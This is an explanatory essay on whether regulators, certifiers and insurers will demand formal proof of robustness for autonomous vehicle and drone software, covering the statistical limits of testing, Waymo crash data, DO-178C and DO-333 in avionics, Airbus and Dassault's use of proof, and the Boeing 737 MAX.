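# Formal proof of robustness for autonomous vehicle and drone software: what certifiers, regulators and insurers demand

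## What a proof of robustness is, and the argument that it will be demanded

Autonomous vehicles are cars, aircraft and drones that steer themselves for some or all of a journey. Many divide the work between two systems. A perception system uses data from cameras and other sensors to estimate where the vehicle is and what surrounds it. It usually relies on neural networks, which are programs that learn from examples instead of following rules written by a programmer. A control system uses the estimate to decide whether to brake, turn or climb. A mistake in either system can kill people. Quanta Magazine's *How to Guarantee the Safety of Autonomous Vehicles* reports that the US road safety regulator counted nearly 400 crashes of cars using some form of autonomous control in the ten months to May 2022, and that six people died in them.

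Somebody has to decide that such software is safe enough for public roads or airspace. The European Union uses type approval for cars, which means an authority must approve a vehicle design before it can be sold. The United States uses self-certification for cars, which means the manufacturer declares that its product meets the rules and the authority can check afterwards. Aircraft need advance approval, which the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) calls type certification. How much evidence a developer must produce often depends on an assurance level, a grade that reflects how bad a failure would be. Flight controls, for example, need far more evidence than cabin lights. The developer may then assemble the evidence into a safety case, a structured argument that the system is acceptably safe for a stated use.

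Some researchers hold that this evidence will have to include mathematical proof, and that regulators, certifiers and insurers will therefore come to demand it. It matters whether an authority requires proof, accepts it, recommends it or doesn't mention it, but people who write about the subject often fail to distinguish between these.

### A program that squares a speed

Formal verification means proving mathematically, usually with a computer checking the proof, that a system meets its specification for every input the proof covers. The specification is a precise statement of what the software must do or must never do.

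A delivery robot might measure its speed in whole centimetres per second. Its braking routine needs the square of the speed, because stopping distance grows with the square. The program stores the result in an unsigned 16-bit number, which can hold values from 0 to 65,535. A test at a speed of 200 passes because the square, 40,000, fits. At 256 the square is 65,536, one more than the maximum. In many programming languages the stored number then wraps round to 0, and the braking routine calculates a stopping distance of zero while the robot is moving at a jogging pace.

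Suppose the specification requires that, for every whole speed from 0 to 1,000, the stored value equals the square of the speed. A verification tool treats the speed as an unknown, *v*, instead of trying individual speeds, and checks whether any value in the range makes *v*² larger than 65,535. The square grows with the speed, and 255² is 65,025 while 256² is 65,536, so the property holds up to 255 and fails for every speed above it. The tool reports one of the failing speeds as a counterexample. If the programmer switches to 32-bit arithmetic and storage, which can hold values above four billion, the same reasoning proves the property, because no speed in the range has a square above 1,000,000.

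A tester could run all 1,001 speeds. But a program with two 32-bit inputs has about 18 billion billion input combinations, and testing them all at a billion a second would take about 585 years. An argument about ranges need not get longer as the number of combinations grows. A slide in the talk *Role of Formal Verification in Certifying Autonomous Vehicles* makes this point by distinguishing model checking, a method that explores every state a model of the system can reach, from very extensive testing. Model checking considers all possible executions and returns either a proof or a counterexample.

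A proof is only as reliable as the tool and the specification behind it. A verification method is sound if it never declares a false statement proved. A sound tool cannot pass the 16-bit program for speeds up to 1,000, though it may fail to reach a result or report an error in a correct program. Not all code checkers are sound. *Towards a Framework for Certification of Reliable Autonomous Systems* (Fisher, Mascardi and colleagues, 2020) points out that static analysers, which examine code without running it, can miss errors and so create unfounded trust in the software. Even a sound tool would have passed the 16-bit program if the specification had put the robot's top speed at 255, but the proof would not have covered a robot rolling downhill at 300.

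### Robust code and robust networks

Robustness means continued correct behaviour when inputs are abnormal, noisy or slightly changed. Ordinary code is robust if it can handle faulty input, such as a missing sensor reading or a negative speed. The 16-bit program would be robust in this sense if it responded to a speed of 256 by raising a fault and slowing the robot. A neural network, by contrast, is robust if its output stays correct when its input changes a little, so that it still recognises a stop sign when a few pixels darken. Luckcuck (2020), in *Using Formal Methods for Autonomous Systems*, says a key property to check is whether a network could classify two inputs differently when they look identical to a person.

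Proof is easier for ordinary code than for a learned model. The University of York's *Verification of the learned model* explains that formal methods traditionally assume that engineers determine what a system does by designing it, and that an analyst can read the system's properties off its source code. Engineers design how a machine learning system learns, but not what it will learn. Camera inputs also can't be specified as a simple range, such as speeds from 0 to 1,000, because nobody can write down the set of all pictures that contain a stop sign.

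### What people mean by "formal proof"

Strictly speaking, a formal proof is a theorem, like the one about the 32-bit program. In business and regulation, "proof" often means a documented demonstration that satisfies an official or a customer. The Information's *Safety Standards Trends for Autonomous Vehicles* reports on an industry session titled "Proving the Robots are Safe", where executives from the robotaxi developer Motional and the delivery robot maker Nuro discussed how to win the trust of regulators and customers. Their industry's usual evidence was a mix of simulation and real-world tests, without standard metrics. A statistical showing differs from both kinds of proof. It is a statement, made with a given confidence, that a system behaves well at least a given fraction of the time under conditions like those sampled.

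One study can contain both a theorem and statistical evidence, and it takes some care to tell which supports its conclusion. In *Refining Perception Contracts*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2023) studied an aircraft that uses a camera to find its way to a runway, starting 2.3 kilometres out. They could not specify what the neural network should output for every image, so they wrote a "perception contract", which gives, for each true position of the aircraft, a region within which the estimated position must fall. They then computed every position the aircraft could reach if its estimates kept to the contract, and showed that all of them lie within a safe corridor. Quanta Magazine compares this to driving with a poor speedometer. If it is never wrong by more than 5 mph, a driver who keeps the reading 5 mph below the limit will not speed.

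The theorem assumes that every estimate from the perception software falls within the contract, and the team tested this assumption by sampling. Across about 40,000 combinations of position and lighting, 92.4% of the estimates fell within the contract, from which the team calculated with 99.9% confidence that the true rate is at least 90%. In 30 further simulated landings, 410 of some 30,000 estimates fell outside it, an average of nearly fourteen per landing, but all 30 landings stayed in the corridor. The mathematics is correct, but its condition does not quite hold, so the case for this system rests partly on simulation. The analysis was still useful because it identified lighting in which the team could not prove the landing safe, including sun glare that hid the runway markings. Eight of ten simulated landings in these excluded conditions broke the safety requirement.

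Sayan Mitra of the University of Illinois, who leads this research, told Quanta that his team can prove that a system is safe if the network's errors stay within bounds, and can then give a "statistical guarantee" about whether they do.

### The argument

The case for expecting a demand for proof has four premises:

1. Testing cannot show the reliability that these vehicles need.
2. Older safety industries already use proof.
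3. Proof is feasible for autonomous systems, or at least for their critical parts.
4. Regulators and insurers have the power to ask for proof, and a motive.

Fisher and colleagues, who give the fullest version of the argument, call formal methods "the most solid and reliable way" to certify autonomous software. An exhaustive method can establish the absence of bad behaviour as well as the presence of good behaviour, they argue, which testing can never do. Their approach would ask a lot of regulators, because today's standards are written in prose for human readers and no tool can turn them into specifications ready for checking. Regulators would have to state things a pilot knows without being told, such as that a missing wing is a fault. They would also have to specify how much the system must do, since an air traffic program could avoid every conflict by grounding every aircraft.

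Mitra objects that certification now rests on standardised processes, and that following a process "does not guarantee that the end-product is safe" (Roehrs, 2020, *Mitra contributes to aircraft research controls*). His "dream" is a tool that takes an aircraft's control code and proves that it does the right thing. Researchers at the National Robotarium, a British robotics centre, write in The Conversation's *Perfecting self-driving cars* that developers still need to prove that the safety rules they teach a car will hold in situations it has never met. Embedded Computing Design's *Where the software meets the road* tells the car industry and highway agencies that keeping software within a safe envelope requires formal, systematic methods.

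Nearly all of these statements are about what certifiers *should* do, or about what engineering needs. Fisher and colleagues come nearest to a forecast when they write that they would expect the academic work on formal methods for robots to influence regulation in the future. The first three premises, if true, support the claim that certifiers should demand proof. They will demand it only if regulators and insurers have the power and motives to make that happen.

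The premise about testing is the strongest. Testing has no natural stopping point, and Mitra describes people who test "until they've exhausted their resources and patience". The benchmark is also severe. Scientific American puts it at one fatal crash in 411 years of continuous driving. *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (2026), a paper on certifying neural networks for aircraft, reports that initial guidance from the FAA and its European counterpart EASA calls for evidence of stable behaviour across all the conditions in which a system will operate, and holds that statistical testing alone cannot supply it. But monitoring in service or tighter limits on use might fill the gap, so the need for more than testing does not yet establish a need for formal proof.

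Fisher and colleagues cite two examples from older industries, but neither shows an authority requiring proof. IEC 61508, a general standard for safety-related electronics, recommends formal methods at all but the lowest of its assurance levels. In aviation, a supplement to the main software standard covers developers who choose to use formal methods.

Whether proof is feasible depends on the part of the vehicle. Fisher and colleagues split an autonomous system into a layer of reactions (an autopilot holding a course), a layer of rules (the rules of the air or the road) and a layer of principles, for the unexpected case in which breaking a rule may be right. For cars, they consider existing techniques sufficient for reactions and rules, but say the requirements for principles do not exist yet. In May 2025 the University of Illinois's AVIATE Center led a demonstration of learning-based flight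 software with formal safety guarantees, including an autonomous emergency landing. But *Agentic Harness for Drone Command and Control* (2026), which has a large language model command drones, states that present methods cannot verify the model. One obstacle is its billions of parameters. Another, which looks harder to overcome, is that no formal specification exists of a correct answer to a request in plain language. The paper's roadmap proposes verifying the checks around the model instead. Designers can also avoid part of the problem by choosing other methods. AIAA's *Autonomous Aerospace Systems Research and Development Priorities* (2025), from the American aerospace engineers' society, notes that machine learning is not the only path to autonomy and advises weighing its benefits against the difficulty of verification.

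Even when a proof is feasible, someone must still decide how much risk is acceptable. Bakirtzis, Carr and colleagues advocate formal methods, but they write in *Dynamic Certification for Autonomous Systems* (2022) that these methods "do not guide the translation of our desired values and acceptable risk" into a model. Their example is a drone that must land on the spot whenever it loses its wireless connection, in streets where a delivery robot is also at work. The specification requires that the drone never share a landing place with the robot before delivering its package. Assuming at first that the drone is as likely to lose the connection as to regain it, the team calculated that the mission succeeds at least about 93% of the time. The calculation doesn't settle whether a city should tolerate a failure rate of up to about one in fourteen.

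They propose certifying a drone for particular uses in particular places, and revising the list as evidence comes in from the laboratory, supervised trials and monitored service. An authority might permit flights only where the chance of losing the connection is below 15%, or have the drone land on rooftops, where the robot cannot be. A formal model gives "partial proof of safe deployment" and testing supplies the rest. This gives proof a more modest role than Fisher and colleagues have in mind, and an authority could adopt the approach without requiring a complete proof.

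The premise about power and motive has the least support. A certifier can demand proof only if the system goes through certification, and in the survey *On the Practices of Autonomous Systems Development* (2025), only 24% of 41 respondents said that theirs had. As for insurers, *AI, Insurance, and the Future of Autonomous Mobility with Precision Autonomy*, published by the vendor Infosys, calls insurance a "regulatory and trust layer" for autonomous machines, but it envisions underwriting that adapts continuously to operating conditions, not proof. Manufacturers have their own motive. Intel once proposed to prove mathematically that a self-driving car was not to blame for a crash, an idea that The Drive's *Intel wants to use math to prove self-driving cars are safe* described as appealing because every crash is a potential public relations disaster. Such a proof would concern fault, and people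 can die in crashes that are not the car's fault.

Regulators also feel pressure to move faster. *Congress Seeks to Streamline Advanced Air Mobility Certification* (Inman, Fischer and colleagues, 2026) describes a bipartisan bill that would streamline FAA type certification for electric air taxis and similar aircraft, a process that has historically taken years. Faster certification could still involve formal proof. *Computing on the Fly* (2026), a set of recommendations on drone computing, suggests that within four to six years authorities could combine monitoring, periodic audits and formal verification of the update process, so that developers would not need full recertification after each software change. Developers would then adopt proof because it is quicker than recertification.

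## Why test miles and flight hours cannot show very low failure rates

The claim that testing cannot show very low failure rates rests on a short calculation. Suppose a system has the same small chance, *p*, of failing in every hour of use, regardless of what happened earlier. Its chance of getting through *n* hours without a failure is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, which is very close to e⁻ⁿᵖ when *p* is small. To rule out a failure rate of *p* or worse with the usual 95% confidence, a tester needs a failure-free run so long that a system with that rate would have had at most a 5% chance of completing it. That means e⁻ⁿᵖ must be at most 0.05, so *np* must be at least ln 20, or about 3. The tester therefore needs about 3/*p* hours without a failure.

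Testing is practical for modest targets. Ruling out a failure rate of one per thousand hours takes 3,000 hours, or about four months of continuous running. But a target ten times stricter needs a test ten times longer, and any failure during the test extends it further.

### A billion flight hours

The most commonly quoted figure for airliners is less than one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, point out that this is not excessive. In a fleet of 1,000 aircraft with a 30-year life, it leaves roughly a one in ten chance that a given critical system will fail catastrophically at least once, and each aircraft has many such systems. Under the 3/*p* rule, showing this rate would take 3 billion hours without a failure. One aircraft flying around the clock would need about 340,000 years,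 and a thousand aircraft would need about 340 years.

*The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, by the NASA engineers Butler and Finelli (1993), examines ways around this and finds none that work. One idea is to fix bugs as they appear, plot the falling failure rate and extrapolate. In an experiment they reanalysed, a program's chance of failing on a given input fell from 98% after the first bug fix to 0.08% after the sixth. If the trend continued, the program would reach the aviation target after 23 fixes, but finding the twenty-third bug would take about 340,000 years of running. Another idea is to test faster than real time. This helps with systems that act rarely, but flight controls handle ten or more inputs a second, and the tester also has to work out the right answer to each one.

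Another approach is redundancy, in which three teams write the same program separately and the computer takes a majority vote. If each version fails once in a million runs, and the failures are independent, two versions will fail together only about three times in a trillion. But when Knight and Leveson ran 27 versions of one program on a million inputs, the versions failed together far more often than they would if their failures were independent. An engineer who cannot assume independence has to measure the rate of shared failures, which takes as long as testing the whole system. Butler and Finelli give the example of versions that each fail once in 100,000 hours and fail together once in 10 million. A century of testing would probably turn up no shared failure, and the engineer would wrongly conclude that the system was hundreds of times more reliable than it is.

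Their conclusion is also a problem for advocates of formal proof. At these failure rates, no experiment can settle whether redundancy or formal verification produces more reliable software, so anyone who prefers verification must defend the choice by reasoning or by extrapolating from less reliable systems.

Littlewood and Strigini reached a similar limit with a different argument. If an observer starts with no opinion about a system and watches it run for some time without failing, the observer should give even odds that it will run for as long again without failing. Even odds of a billion more failure-free hours therefore require a billion failure-free hours of observation. Debugging also has diminishing returns, because the faults that cause frequent failures tend to show up first. In one command and control system, nearly twelve times as much running time improved the average time between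 failures less than fourfold.

Littlewood and Strigini did not set a universal numerical limit, though others have read one into their work. In *Validation of ultra-high dependability… – 20 years on* (2011), they wrote that the limit depends on the system and on the evidence an assessor can collect. By then, cheap computing had made very long simulated tests feasible, and the doubt had shifted to whether the simulator and the program that marks the answers right or wrong could be trusted.

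### 275 million miles

For cars, the usual benchmark is the human driver. In the RAND Corporation report *Driving to Safety*, Kalra and Paddock (2016) started from the 2013 US rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. By the same calculation, autonomous cars would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show that they match this rate. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at an average of 25 miles per hour would need about 12.5 years to cover that distance.

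That calculation covers the easier case, in which the cars have a perfect record. If they do kill people, but 20% less often than human drivers, a test with an 80% chance of detecting the difference needs about 11 billion miles, or some 500 years for the same fleet. Injuries and crashes are much more common than deaths, so testing for them takes far fewer miles. With a perfect record, 3.9 million miles would be enough for reported injuries and 1.6 million for reported crashes. Detecting a 20% improvement would take 161 million miles for injuries and 65 million for crashes.

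The benchmark also changes over time. According to *Risk Assessment of Autonomous Driving* (2026), the US rate has ranged from about 1.1 to 1.4 per 100 million miles since 2014. At 1.4, the required failure-free distance drops to about 214 million miles, without any change in the cars.

All these figures apply only if the system being tested stays the same, and software rarely does. A bug fix can introduce a new fault, and Littlewood and Strigini note that there is no upper limit to the harm a bad fix can do. To be sure that the new version is at least as reliable as the old one, the developer has to run it for a long time without a failure. Strictly, the count of failure-free miles goes back to zero with every release. That is too harsh for a trivial change, but an assessor who wants to count the old miles needs a reason to think the new version is no worse.

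### What a large fleet can show

In 2016 the leading test fleet, Google's, had driven about 1.3 million miles in autonomous mode. By the end of June 2026 its successor, the robotaxi company Waymo, had driven 271.3 million miles with nobody at the wheel, in Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. That is enough to compare Waymo's injury rates with those of human drivers, and the differences are large.

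| Crashes, whoever was at fault | Expected from human drivers over the same distance | Waymo | Reduction | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | about 58 | about 3 | 95% | 85% to 99% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | about 437 | about 80 | 82% | 77% to 85% |
| Any reported injury | about 1,024 | about 183 | 82% | 79% to 85% |

The counts are calculated from Waymo's published percentages and differences. The intervals are calculated from those counts using the exact Poisson method, which is standard for rare events, with the human rate treated as known. Waymo uses closely related methods and reports large, statistically significant reductions. It also reports 93% fewer crashes that injured pedestrians and 86% fewer that injured cyclists.

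The comparison group is all human drivers in the same counties, including drunk and distracted ones. Waymo takes their crashes from police records, leaves out freeways, and gives more weight to the neighbourhoods where its own cars drive most. It raises the human rate for "any reported injury" to allow for the estimated 32% of injury crashes that are never reported to the police. It doesn't make this correction for the other two outcomes, which probably makes human drivers look safer than they are. On the other hand, the comparison does not adjust for time of day, and none of the cities has much snow.

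Other work supports the result. Waymo's researchers published an earlier version in a peer-reviewed journal, *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks* (Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, 2025), which covered 56.7 million miles. The largest reduction was in collisions between vehicles at intersections. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) also supports it, by comparing the mix of crash types across all driverless operators, a method that needs no mileage figures. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) reports that insurance claims do too.

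Waymo's driving record has shown its cars to be safe in terms of injuries, but not yet in terms of deaths. Waymo does not report deaths separately because it has not driven enough miles for a statistically meaningful comparison. Its total is now almost exactly Kalra and Paddock's 275 million miles, but their figure assumed no deaths and one unchanging design. The total was just over 220 million at the end of March, according to Waymo's June 2026 update, so the fleet added about 50 million in three months. At that pace, 11 billion miles would take more than fifty years. If Waymo has cut deaths as sharply as serious injuries, the difference will show up far sooner, but nobody can assume that in advance. Some narrower questions also remain open. For example, Waymo's cars had nine head-on collisions in which an airbag deployed, against an expected 13, and the gap is too small to rule out chance.

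Waymo also pools the miles from all its software releases, because splitting them would leave too few for each. The total therefore describes the service over its history, and a faulty release last month would barely change it. The results also come after the authority or the company has had to decide whether to put the cars on the road. Waymo uses its safety case, rather than these figures, to judge beforehand whether a release is safe enough.

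### Counting what the developer knew beforehand

Kalra and Paddock's calculation uses only a car's miles as evidence, but a developer also has design reviews, simulations and perhaps proofs before the first public mile. Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, show how to include this earlier evidence. Their method, conservative Bayesian inference, starts from a limited statement of belief, such as "we are 90% confident that the car meets its engineering goal". Many different sets of detailed beliefs fit that statement, and the method uses the one that leads to the most pessimistic conclusion.

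In their main example the goal is a car 100 times safer than a human driver, and the assessor is 90% confident that the developer has met it. The remaining 10% could cover anything from a slightly disappointing car to a lethal one. The most pessimistic assumption is that the car is only just worse than a human driver, since a lethal car would soon give itself away. The odds are then 9 to 1 in favour of the good car, and 95% confidence means odds of 19 to 1. The clean run must therefore be about 2.1 times as likely with the good car as with the bad one. Over 69 million miles, the good car has a 99% chance of killing nobody and the bad one a 47% chance, which is the ratio needed. So 69 million miles are enough to claim that the car is at least as safe as a human driver, where Kalra and Paddock needed 275 million. (The two kinds of 95% differ. Theirs is a property of the test, and this one is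 a degree of belief about the car.)

The saving comes entirely from starting with 90% confidence. An assessor who starts with 10% needs 476 million miles. The saving also depends on a record without deaths. With 43 deaths, even an assessor who starts with 90% confidence needs about 79 billion miles to support a claim of being 20% safer than human drivers, compared with 5 billion by the classical method. No number of miles without a death can justify a claim stronger than the original engineering goal.

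The same method can be used to estimate how many clean miles a software update needs. Suppose the old version has driven the 69 million it needed. If the assessor is 99% confident that the new version is no worse, the new version needs about 19 million more. At 80% confidence, it needs about 170 million, which is more than the old version needed from scratch. The requirement is higher because the assessor began with a strong belief about the old version and has only a weaker one about the new. The old version's success is also consistent with it having been excellent and the update having made it worse.

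Changes in driving conditions raise the same difficulty. *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao, 2026) examines an unchanged car that moves from winter to summer driving in one city, with 90% confidence that summer is no more dangerous. In this case, 1,000 failure-free winter scenarios provided about as much evidence of summer safety as 120 failure-free summer ones. Poor records can do more damage. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) examines a safety monitor whose log records that it made an error but not whether it braked unnecessarily or missed a real hazard. Even an assessor who tries to use such a log cautiously can be dangerously optimistic.

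Proof can add to the starting confidence in this calculation. Zhao and colleagues suggest that much of the 90% might come from a simple backup system, free of machine learning, that brings the car to a safe stop and that engineers can verify by conventional means. They would estimate this confidence from the fraction of similar systems, with similar proofs, that turned out to be free of safety faults after long use. Littlewood and Strigini complained in 2011 that nobody was collecting this information. In their view, proof supports the belief that a program has no faults at all, but gives no failure rate for a program that has some. The chance of a flaw in the proof or its specification limits how much confidence the proof can add.

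A certifier who accepts this arithmetic can choose from several kinds of further evidence. Kalra and Paddock recommend simulation, scenario tests, mathematical modelling, pilot projects and rules that change as evidence comes in, but they do not mention formal verification. Littlewood and Strigini favour small changes to designs with a good record, and separate safety mechanisms so that no single program has to be almost perfect. The certifier has to compare formal proof with these options on cost and on how much confidence it adds.

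## Aircraft software, where proof may replace some tests

For decades, aviation authorities have set a maximum failure rate for each dangerous event in an aircraft, such as the loss of its flight controls. For software, they ask for evidence that the developer worked out what the program should do and checked that it does that and nothing else. They do not require tests showing that the program meets the failure rate. The main standard for this evidence is DO-178C, which the US standards body RTCA published in December 2011 and its European counterpart EUROCAE issued as ED-12C a month later. A supplement, DO-333, lets developers offer proofs in place of some tests.

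### From a failure to a list of objectives

Approval begins with a safety assessment of the aircraft, before anyone looks at code. According to *ML meets aerospace* (Luettig, Akhiat and Daw, 2024), safety engineers list the ways each function can fail, grade each failure by its effect, and set the highest probability per flight hour that the design may allow. The grade depends on where the function is used. The paper gives the example of a system that identifies which lamp is plugged into a socket. If the system detects no lamps, the failure has no safety effect in cabin lighting, because the emergency lights are enough to see by. The same failure is hazardous in the emergency lights. If the system mistakes another device for a lamp, it could start a fire, so that failure is graded catastrophic.

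The worst effect then fixes the software level, and the level fixes which of the standard's objectives apply.

| Level | Worst effect of a failure | Objectives | Code that the tests must exercise |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Catastrophic: loss of the aircraft | 71 | Every condition, shown to affect the outcome by itself |
| B | Hazardous: serious injuries | 69 | Every decision, both ways |
| C | Major: much smaller safety margins | 62 | Every statement |
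| D | Minor: a nuisance to the crew | 26 | No set amount |
| E | None | 0 | No set amount |

Cofer (2012) remarks in *Formal Methods and DO-178C* that the standard gives no explicit rationale for which objectives belong to which level. It also assigns no failure rate to any of them. A level A program has been through more checks than a level C program, and engineers believe it is more reliable, but nobody has measured by how much.

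An objective defines what the developer must achieve and leaves the method open. One objective is that the executable code complies with the low-level requirements, which define what each function must compute. High-level requirements define what the program as a whole must do. The developer submits a plan for meeting the objectives, carries it out, and earns certification credit when the authority accepts the evidence. Cofer, then at the avionics maker Rockwell Collins, describes a typical submission as a long explanation of why the test tool is acceptable and why 1,000 tests are enough, followed "almost incidentally" by the results.

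Developers must derive the tests from the requirements and include some with abnormal inputs. DO-178C calls tests with abnormal inputs robustness tests, using "robustness" in the sense that applies to ordinary code. Developers then measure structural coverage, which is how much of the code the tests exercised.

Level A requires the strictest form, modified condition/decision coverage. Suppose a program raises the spoilers, wing panels that help slow an aircraft after landing, if the pilot has armed them and either the left or the right wheel carries weight. A single test in which the spoilers rise executes the statement that raises them, which is enough for level C. Level B needs a second test in which they stay down. At level A, the tests must show that each of the three conditions can change the outcome while the others stay the same. Four tests are enough to show this. In the first, the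 spoilers are armed and only the left wheel carries weight, so they rise. The second differs only in that the spoilers are disarmed, and they stay down. In the third, they are armed but neither wheel carries weight, so they stay down. The fourth adds weight to the right wheel, and they rise. A decision with ten conditions needs at least 11 tests, out of 1,024 possible combinations.

Structural coverage is a weak check for numerical errors. The delivery robot's 16-bit squaring program contains no decisions, so one test at a speed of 200 covers it completely, even at level A, but misses the overflow. Engineers following DO-178C also test the edges of each input's range, and a test at 1,000 would expose the fault. Tests that meet both requirements can still miss a fault that appears only at a few values in the middle of a range.

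### What DO-333 asks of a proof

The FAA and EASA both accept formal proof for aircraft software, but neither requires it. The FAA's *Airborne Software Development Assurance Using EUROCAE ED-12( ) and RTCA DO-178( )* (2017), an advisory circular that was still active in March 2026, calls DO-178C "an acceptable means, but not the only means" of complying with the regulations. Developers who choose DO-178C should meet every objective for their software's level, and should apply DO-333 if they use formal methods. EASA's *AMC 20-115D* (2017), the European counterpart, is not mandatory either, but EASA must approve any alternative, which must give an equivalent level of software safety. The FAA circular doesn't recommend proof over testing, even at level A.

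DO-333 lets developers choose how much to use formal methods, which might address "a small set of objectives" or supply most of the verification evidence. But a proof earns credit only if the developer can defend it, and the supplement's requirements for doing so are fairly demanding.

The method must be sound, and the developer must document why it is. A clean result from an unsound tool cannot replace a test. The developer must also describe and justify every assumption, such as the range of values a sensor can deliver or the way the aircraft's computer rounds numbers. Most requirements are first written in English, so somebody must check that the mathematical version means the same thing. In a cockpit display project that Cofer describes, independent reviewers compared each formula with the English original.

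A further difficulty is that proof tools usually read source code, while the aircraft runs the executable code that a compiler makes from it. Moy and Ledinot (2013), in *Testing or Formal Verification*, explain that developers address this by avoiding language features that are hard to trace, choosing compiler settings that preserve the program's structure, and analysing how the compiler translates each construct. Developers could instead qualify the compiler, which means satisfying the authority that it is trustworthy, but few do because of the effort. Proof tools generally need qualification too before their results can count as evidence. Few had been qualified when NASA funded a study that simulated the process for two proof tools.

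A developer who meets these conditions can use proof instead of tests to show that the code satisfies its requirements, for both normal and abnormal inputs. The developer also no longer measures structural coverage, since a proof involves no test runs. But measuring coverage also helps reveal missing requirements and code that no requirement calls for, and a proof can leave both undetected. For example, a function might compute exactly the required result and also overwrite a value that another function needs.

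DO-333 therefore substitutes four other activities. First, the developer shows that the proofs cover every requirement. Second, the developer shows that the requirements specify an output for every input condition and an input condition for every output. Third, the developer shows that no output depends on data it shouldn't depend on. Fourth, someone has to look for code that no requirement explains, and DO-333 requires this search to use review or analysis "other than formal". Moy and Ledinot explain that any tool practical enough to use would miss some of this code. They also acknowledge that formal methods cannot detect every missing requirement. The second activity would catch a requirement that specifies what to do above 100 knots but not below it, though it would miss a hazard that nobody thought of.

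Even developers who rely heavily on proof still test the integrated software on the real hardware. They do this partly to check timing and partly to gather some of the evidence that the compiler translated the code correctly.

### Who has used it

Airbus began replacing some tests with proof before the rules provided for it. From 2001 a group at the company moved proof tools from research into the teams that write avionics software. The older DO-178B treated proof as an addition to testing, so Airbus had to agree with the authorities that its approach was an acceptable alternative. *Formal Verification Workbench for Airbus Avionics Software*, by Duprat, Favre-Felix and Souyris, describes the introduction of proof for a critical application on the A380 airliner, where it replaced unit testing, the testing of each function separately. The rest of the development process stayed much the same,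 which probably helped.

Airbus calls the technique unit proof. During design, an engineer writes a contract for each function in the C language, stating what must be true of its inputs and what will then be true of its outputs. A programmer writes the function, and a tool tries to prove that it fulfils the contract. By 2013 unit proof had replaced some of the testing on the A380, the A350 and the A400M military transport. Moy and Ledinot report that it took less effort overall than unit testing, even including the added analysis of the compiler's output, mainly because the tool can repeat the proofs automatically when the code changes. They do not quantify the saving. Moy's employer sells proof tools, Ledinot's uses them, and one of their co-authors worked at Airbus, so an independent estimate would be useful.

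Airbus's best-known proof tool, Astrée, has a different role. It checks for run-time errors, such as a division by zero or a number too large for its storage. Using a method called abstract interpretation, it calculates a range certain to contain every value a variable can take, and raises an alarm if any value in that range could cause an error. Some alarms are false because the ranges can be too wide, but a program that produces no alarms has no errors of these kinds. Its developers at the École normale supérieure in Paris reported that in November 2003 it analysed the primary flight control software of the Airbus A340, 132,000 lines of C, in 80 minutes on an ordinary PC and raised no alarms. According to Moy and Ledinot, Airbus used this sort of analysis to add confidence and did not replace tests with it.

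Dassault, which makes the Falcon business jets, published more detail about the work involved. Its engineers experimented with proving that abnormal inputs could not break the assumptions built into the flight control software, in units of roughly 50,000 lines. Abstract interpretation proved about 85% of the few hundred properties, and automated theorem provers proved the rest. The first set-up took one person about a month, and each new release then saved about a month, so a single release gained nothing. The proofs replaced arguments that engineers had made by hand for each case, although Moy and Ledinot present them as a replacement for robustness testing. By their account, Dassault had never covered these properties by testing, because suitable tests would have been costly and inconclusive.

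Proof can also be worth its cost without replacing any tests, because it can find errors early, when they are cheap to fix. In Cofer's cockpit display project, the team used model checking on software that decides which information appears on which screen. They checked 563 properties and found 98 design errors. One subsystem had about 10³⁷ possible states, far too many to test individually. The company then generated the source code from the corrected design and tested it conventionally.

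In 2012, soon after DO-333 appeared, NASA commissioned Boeing and Rockwell Collins to show applicants and certifiers what acceptable evidence might look like. NASA expected the industry to need more guidance than DO-333 before formal methods became part of normal practice. The resulting report, Cofer and Miller's *DO-333 Case Studies*, covers a flight guidance system, which calculates the pitch and roll needed to follow a chosen course. One study used theorem proving, another model checking and the third abstract interpretation, and each produced evidence that could satisfy particular DO-178C objectives. Cofer and Miller say that these worked examples do not amount to a complete certification effort.

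*Formalise to automate* (Brahmi, Delmas and colleagues, 2018) reported that the techniques were ready for large-scale use and that Airbus was revising all its design and verification processes to use them. Language models may make formal proof more appealing. In tests by Wei, Zhu and colleagues (2026), a model that received feedback from three proof tools produced fully verified control code for small robots in all 15 attempts, although the team describes the evidence as only a step towards certification.

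Aviation's record supports the claim that an older safety industry uses proof, but it gives much less support to the prediction that regulators will demand it. Airbus and Dassault adopted proof because verification is expensive. Moy and Ledinot cite projects that spend up to seven times as much on verification as on the rest of development. The authorities allowed the companies to use proof rather than requiring it.

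### The Boeing 737 MAX

Conventional approval already seems good at ensuring that software implements its requirements, which is what code proofs check. Moy and Ledinot wrote in 2013 that, since DO-178B came out in 1992, no deaths had been attributed to software that failed to implement its requirements. They added that errors in aircraft in service tend to be in the requirements themselves. Two crashes five years later showed how serious such an error can be.

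The 737 MAX had larger engines than earlier 737s, mounted further forward, which changed how the aircraft handled when its nose was high. Boeing added a flight control function called MCAS to compensate. When a sensor indicated that the wing was meeting the air at too steep an angle, MCAS tilted the horizontal stabiliser on the tail to push the nose down. It used one of the aircraft's two angle-of-attack sensors at a time and could act again a few seconds after the pilots corrected it. In October 2018 the sensor on a Lion Air flight read about 21 degrees too high, and MCAS pushed the nose down again and again until the crew lost control. An Ethiopian Airlines flight crashed in March 2019 after another false reading. The two crashes killed 346 people.

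In both cases MCAS received a high angle and moved the stabiliser, essentially as Boeing had designed it to do. The mistakes were in the design and in the hazard assessment behind it. The US National Transportation Safety Board found that Boeing had rated an unwanted activation in normal flight as "major" because it assumed pilots would quickly recognise and counter it. Boeing tested that assumption in a simulator, but did not simulate a failed sensor and the confusing warnings it would trigger in the cockpit. Indonesia's accident investigators concluded that the assumptions about pilots followed industry guidelines but were wrong, and that they had allowed the reliance on one sensor to meet all the certification requirements.

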